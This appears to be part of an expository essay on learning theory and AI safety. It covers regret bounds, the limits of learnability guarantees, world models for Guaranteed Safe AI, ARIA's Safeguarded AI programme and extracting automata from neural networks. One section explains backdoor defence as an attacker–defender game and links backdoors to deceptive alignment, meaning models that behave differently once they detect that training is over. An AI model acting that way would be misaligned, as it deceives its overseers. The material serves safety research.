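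The positive results above assume that the true environment belongs to the hypothesis class. One way to relax this assumption is to let the guarantee weaken as the environment gets further from the class. In what Kosoy calls agnostic reinforcement learning, the regret after T steps is the sum of a term that grows more slowly than T, as before, and a term proportional to T times the distance from the true environment to the nearest hypothesis. If the nearest hypothesis is slightly wrong, the agent may keep losing a small amount on every step, no matter how much it learns. Andrea Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of this form for agents that estimate the value of actions directly, without a model of the environment.

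Infra-Bayesianism instead measures regret against what a partial hypothesis guarantees. For a set Λ of environments, this guaranteed reward is

V(Λ) = max over π of min over μ in Λ of E[reward | π, μ].

If the true environment belongs to Λ, the agent's regret is V(Λ) minus its expected reward. If a hypothesis covers how the doors in a building work but not how the people inside behave, a successful learner eventually earns at least as much reward as someone who understood the doors could guarantee if the people were as unhelpful as possible. That guarantee may be weak if the reward depends more on the people than on the doors. The podcast AXRP (2021) also presented the framework as a way to handle environments that can simulate the agent and treat it better or worse depending on what it will do later.

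In May 2024, Kosoy published an analysis of linear bandits with hypotheses of this kind, and a paper with Appel followed in April 2025. In the later paper, each hypothesis assigns a convex set of probability distributions to every decision, and an adversary can choose from this set in response to everything the agent has done. The paper characterises which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1, and its examples include MDPs with a small table of states. Its bounds improve on earlier ones for these examples, but they concern only the amount of data needed. The paper doesn't address computational efficiency, which Kosoy had listed as an open problem for the bandit setting in 2023.

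## What the results allow anyone to prove about a learning agent

Learnability theorems bound how often a learner errs or how much reward it loses. To conclude that an agent will behave safely, we would also have to know that its environment fits the hypothesis class, that no single error is ruinous, that the guarantee still holds in new circumstances, and that the agent pursues the right goal. The usual alternative to such a proof is to test a model and have people try to provoke failures. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out that such testing can uncover dangerous behaviour but can't guarantee that none remains.

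### Whether the world lies in the class

For some engineered systems, realizability is a safe assumption. A lock controller with seven bits of memory has at most 128 states, so some automaton with 128 states describes it exactly. The wider world is harder to fit into a hypothesis class because it contains other agents. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the example of Alice, who predicts Bob by simulating him. If Bob is also simulating Alice, the simulation never finishes. Even AIXI, whose hypotheses cover every computable environment, leaves out worlds that contain another AIXI. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein avoided this problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about agents that consult it. But many such oracles are possible, and all the agents have to use the same one, which amounts to assuming that their designs were coordinated.

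Data can refute the assumption that the environment belongs to the class, but can't confirm it. If an automaton with 100 states and two letters labels the examples, the halving algorithm makes fewer than 1,430 mistakes, so a 1,430th mistake would prove that no such automaton labels them. A learner that has made only ten mistakes can't conclude that such an automaton does, because the environment may lie outside the class in ways that only later examples would reveal.

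Kosoy's main answer is to use infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which leave parts of the world unspecified and give correspondingly weaker guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people check those beliefs. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself have an accurate model, so accurate models are possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the AI's model might be unreadable to people and might not belong to any class for which anyone has proved a theorem.

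### When one mistake is enough

If no mistake costs more than some fixed amount, a mistake bound limits the total cost. LZP makes at most 607 mistakes on the first million symbols of the Fibonacci word, so if each costs at most a pound, the total is at most £607. If a single mistake can be fatal, the same bound is almost worthless, because it doesn't rule out a fatal mistake.

Error rates have the same problem, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of steps. If an agent errs independently with probability ε at each step, its chance of completing n steps without an error is (1 − ε)^n. At the 5% error rate used in earlier examples, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.6%. For a 99% chance of completing a million steps without an error, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. At that error rate, the counting bound for 100-state automata rises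 from 19,900 examples to about 100 billion.

L* does better in one respect, because it makes no errors once a teacher has confirmed its hypothesis. Before that, it may propose 99 wrong automata, and an agent that acts on one of them can come to harm.

If the true hypothesis is in its class, a learner can avoid all mistakes by asking for help whenever the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree. However, it may have to ask up to about a trillion times for a 40-bit password. Kosoy's results on delegation to an advisor also rely on outside knowledge for safety.

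Kosoy regards both irreversible actions and passwords as problems with the usual definition of a guarantee, not with the agent. That is fair for judging the agent's intelligence, but people who depend on the agent need to know whether it will make a fatal mistake, even if no other agent would have done better.

### New circumstances

A PAC guarantee bounds the error on the distribution that supplied the training examples, and a weaker bound holds for similar distributions. If a new distribution makes no string more than ten times as likely as before, the error can grow at most tenfold. The guarantee gives no bound on the error for strings that the old distribution never produced.

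Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that the distribution will change, because powerful AI will create unfamiliar situations. In their example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a safety driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. (The evidence is only moderate, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing.) But once other drivers get used to these cars, they may start to drive more aggressively around them, and the test conditions would no longer match those on the road.

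Mistake bounds are more robust to changes in the inputs. The halving algorithm's bound holds for every sequence of inputs, as long as the same rule still determines the labels. But the bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A learner could make all its remaining mistakes in the week when conditions change, and that may also be when mistakes do the most harm.

### Knowing the world and knowing what to want

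An agent could learn its environment perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal. Most of the theory assumes that the agent observes its reward, so it doesn't address this problem. Kosoy objects that people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria, and argues that a general theory of agents has to allow for such values.

Kosoy shows that scoring each series of observations by the expected value of whatever the agent cares about isn't enough to fix this problem. Suppose an agent receives reports of malaria cases that are honest in one possible world and falsified in another. The expected value averages over both worlds, so an agent with low regret by that measure may do everything possible to improve the reports while people go on suffering in the world where they are false. Kosoy wanted guarantees for each environment separately because we live in only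 one, and the averaging removes that advantage. Agents with different senses also have different observations, so this method gives no common scale for comparing their values.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that an agent can't learn human values from human behaviour alone. For any way of behaving, there is a utility function that rewards exactly that behaviour, and someone with this function would be acting perfectly whatever they believed. More data doesn't remove the ambiguity. Kosoy disagrees, and part of her programme is a theory that would identify agents and their goals from what they do. She has also outlined Physicalist Superimitation, a protocol she describes as hypothetical, in which an AI would learn its user's values and act on them.

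Dalrymple and colleagues want a safety specification, a formal condition that the system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Such a specification demands less than a full account of human values. Engineers already write such conditions for collision avoidance. For a chatbot, "never give harmful advice" is much harder to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable method of reading its beliefs.

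### Detecting hidden changes in a model

Learnability can also help with safety without any theorem about the agent's behaviour. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses learnability to study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger and the same almost everywhere else.

The problem is defined as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a distribution D and a function f from a class F. The trigger t is then drawn at random from D, and the attacker chooses a second function g from F that disagrees with f on t but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or g with t, and the defender must tell which. The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and can draw as many random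 examples as it likes. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could pick it, they could choose two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original.

If computing time is unlimited, the best possible confidence depends on the VC dimension d. Christiano and colleagues prove that it is 1 minus a quantity proportional to dε, or one half, whichever is larger. The defender draws a modest number of examples labelled by the function it received, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. A sample this small will probably miss every altered input, so the new function predicts what the unaltered function would have output. The defender repeats this with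 fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

Automata with 100 states and two letters have a VC dimension of at most about 1,430. If the attacker may alter one input in a million, each vote uses up to 200,000 examples, and the defender wins about 98% of the time. But the learning method in this proof takes exponential time.

Replacing that method with an efficient PAC learner makes the defence efficient too, provided that ε is small enough. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, including conjunctions and noiseless parity rules. This argument doesn't cover finite automata, because Kearns and Valiant showed that no efficient PAC learner for them exists if RSA is secure. L* doesn't help either, because if the defender answers its membership queries by running the automaton it received, L* reconstructs that automaton exactly, including the backdoor. The defence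 needs a learner that generalises from too little data to reveal the change.

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether small Boolean formulas are efficiently defendable. An efficient defence for automata would show that they are, since a small automaton can compute a small formula by reading repeated copies of the input.

A class of functions can be easier to defend than to learn. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of essentially random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no similar function to substitute. The proof assumes that every program has access to a shared source of random answers. A more natural example is the decision tree, which checks one input bit at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches an answer. Nobody seems to know whether small decision trees can be learned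 efficiently from uniformly random examples, but a defender can protect them by counting the checks on a single path.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints and the attacker may change the answer on at most one input in 2^60. The trigger follows a path of length a in the original tree and one of length b in the altered tree. At least one input in 2^(a + b) follows both paths, and the two trees give different answers on every such input, so a + b must be at least 60. A random trigger has only about a one-in-a-million chance of taking 30 or more steps in the original tree, so it almost certainly takes more than 30 in the altered one. The defender therefore raises the alarm whenever a path has 30 or more steps. On an unaltered tree, this gives a false alarm about once in a million inputs.

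Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defence is impossible for the class of all polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist. No polynomial-time defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even if the altered circuit differs from the original on only one input. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can protect every network of moderate size.

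The motive for this work is deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI behaves well in training and differently once it finds signs that training is over. The well-behaved model corresponds to f, the deceptive one to g, and the signs to the trigger. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε should be small, since training would otherwise run into the bad behaviour often enough to remove it. But the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning, and nothing makes it random. A defender who trains a new model on the old one's outputs may also get another deceptive model.

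Christiano and colleagues therefore have more hope for defences that look at how a model reaches its answer, like the one for decision trees, but they know of few examples. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats one simple check of this kind. Letting the defender observe the whole training process might also make defence feasible where the impossibility theorem now rules it out.

### World models for Guaranteed Safe AI

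Dalrymple and colleagues propose Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a safety specification with a world model and a verifier, and lets the AI itself remain a black box. The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee from such a proof depends on how accurate the model is. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that meets the specification in the model also meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The approach therefore needs models with known and very small errors, and few of the classes in earlier sections allow such models to be learned.

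Finite automata come closest to allowing a proof about a learning agent. If a tester can restart a device, L* can learn an automaton for it, and the tester can then quickly check whether that automaton can ever reach a forbidden state. Small MDPs can describe random environments, but a 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires a per-step error ε of about 0.00001. Estimating a distribution over 100 possible next states to that accuracy can take around a trillion visits to each state for each action. Cascades and string machines could describe richer worlds, but they have no efficient learner. Compositional polytope-MDPs still lack regret bounds, and Kosoy's sequence predictors don't handle noise or actions.

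A learner's ε also differs from the ε in this formula. PAC learning limits the average error over the training distribution, while the formula concerns error in the situations that the AI's plan leads to. An AI that searches for plans that look good in the model will tend to find situations where the model is too optimistic. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

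Dalrymple and colleagues accept that exact Bayesian learning of world models is usually infeasible. They hope that neural networks and probabilistic programs can approximate it, with errors that shrink as computing time grows. A verifier would still need to know how large the error is when the AI acts. Nobody can model human behaviour precisely, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. They cite Kosoy's work as one way to do this. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic one, and measure the difference between them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority, but describes them as still "challenging to construct".

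The largest practical effort has moved away from this problem. In 2024, Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme was meant to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the task and moved the £18 million set aside for it to verification tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have the necessary abilities.

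Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. On the programme's web page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA announces £22 million for eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical systems.

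Software suits the method because the program supplies most of the world model, so nobody has to learn that part from data. An earlier US programme showed that this can work when its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann still hopes to extend the method to energy, transport and medical devices, where somebody would again have to establish that the model is accurate. The current programme ends in late 2027.

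### Extracting automata from trained networks

Another way to get a checkable model is to train a neural network first and then use L* to learn an automaton that describes it. Membership queries can be answered by running the network on the string in question. Equivalence queries are harder, because running the network on individual strings can't confirm that an automaton matches it on every string.

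Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, look for the answer in the network's internal states. They group these states into a rough finite model and compare it with the automaton from L*. Where the two disagree, they run the network to find out which is wrong, then correct the automaton or refine the grouping. This search can find errors that ordinary tests miss. One network trained to recognise email addresses had perfect scores on its training and test data but accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign.

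Random testing, Angluin's substitute for the equivalence query, doesn't require access to the network's internals. If the first automaton agrees with the network on about 5,300 random strings, we can be 99% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of strings from the same source. For uniformly random strings of 40 bits, that allows more than a billion disagreements. A model checker may prove that the automaton never accepts a forbidden string, but the network might accept one that the tests missed. Random tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a single trigger.

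Wu points out that researchers usually judge extracted automata on a test set and can prove little about them. He looked for an algorithm that finds a small automaton close to a given network, with disagreements counted more heavily where the network is more confident. His algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its error bound grows exponentially with the square of the number of states. It represents each state by a single string that leads there, so if the network behaves abnormally after that one string, the algorithm can get everything that follows wrong. Wu also has to assume that the network's pattern of confidence is known in advance, because all of that confidence could otherwise be concentrated on one string that nobody would find.

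Newer methods cover more kinds of network. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) learns from records of a network's behaviour and allows an infinite alphabet, such as the numerical vectors that networks take as input. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, Da Silva and Yovine (2026) extract grammars for nested structures from transformers by learning tree automata, using only the network's yes-or-no outputs. An earlier version of their method tested the network only on well-formed strings, so it could not show how the network handled malformed ones. They now also test malformed strings and estimate how far the network is from any grammar of this type, which gives a statistical check on realizability.

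*A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that L* works if the teacher answers both kinds of query correctly. The algorithm is therefore no longer a plausible source of error. However, the teacher could still answer incorrectly, and the network may have no small equivalent automaton, since some transformers are vastly smaller than any automaton equivalent to them.

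### Whether hardness theorems matter for deep learning

Deep learning succeeds on problems for which no general guarantee exists. Critics can reasonably say that the hardness theorems concern automata that encode ciphers, and that nobody trains language models on those. The theorems are compatible with a network either succeeding or failing on ordinary data.

Learning can also be hard in typical cases, not only in rare worst cases. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, study learning on average, where one efficient random process picks a secret and another uses it to produce the data. They prove that efficient learning is possible for all such sources if and only if one-way functions don't exist (in a slightly technical sense). Without one-way functions, a single polynomial-time algorithm modelled on Solomonoff induction could learn all these sources,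 and the number of examples would grow only in proportion to the length of the secret. If one-way functions do exist, there are sources that no efficient algorithm can learn, even when the secret is typical.

This makes Kosoy's bet more precise. Without cryptography, an efficient form of Solomonoff induction could learn to predict any source that an efficient process creates, and prediction wouldn't need a narrower class. But if cryptography is possible, no guarantee can cover all such sources, or even all small automata. Any theorem about why deep learning works must therefore specify some property that ordinary data have and encrypted data lack, and good benchmark results don't identify that property.

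Parity rules offer a clue. *The subset parity learning problem*, an essay for AI safety researchers, explains why gradient descent fails to learn a parity rule over a random hidden set of bits. A guess that includes most of the right bits predicts no better than a guess that includes none, so training never gets credit for partial progress. The essay compares this to hunting for treasure with a device that answers "warmer" or "colder" almost entirely at random. It suggests that networks learn rules they can assemble from simpler pieces, each of which already improves their predictions. (The argument assumes that training averages over many examples.)

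The theorem limits what training on parity labels alone can achieve, so it implies little about what a model trained on other data can do. An advanced language model, for example, could solve a parity problem with the linear algebra it learned from mathematical texts.

Kosoy hopes that complexity measures like the number of LZ77 factors will describe how well deep networks generalise, and she thinks experiments could in principle test this. Such an experiment would have to control how the network receives its data, as parity again shows. If each symbol in a sequence of 1,048,576 is the parity of the same hidden subset of the 20 bits of its position, then each doubling of the sequence either repeats everything so far or repeats it with 0s and 1s swapped. A straight-line program of size 78 can therefore produce the sequence, and LZP makes at most 1,638 mistakes when it reads the symbols in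 order. A network that sees random positions with their symbols has to solve the parity problem instead, and gradient descent would fail at that for positions with enough bits. The sequence has the same number of LZ77 factors in both cases, so one can't predict from that number alone how well a network will learn.
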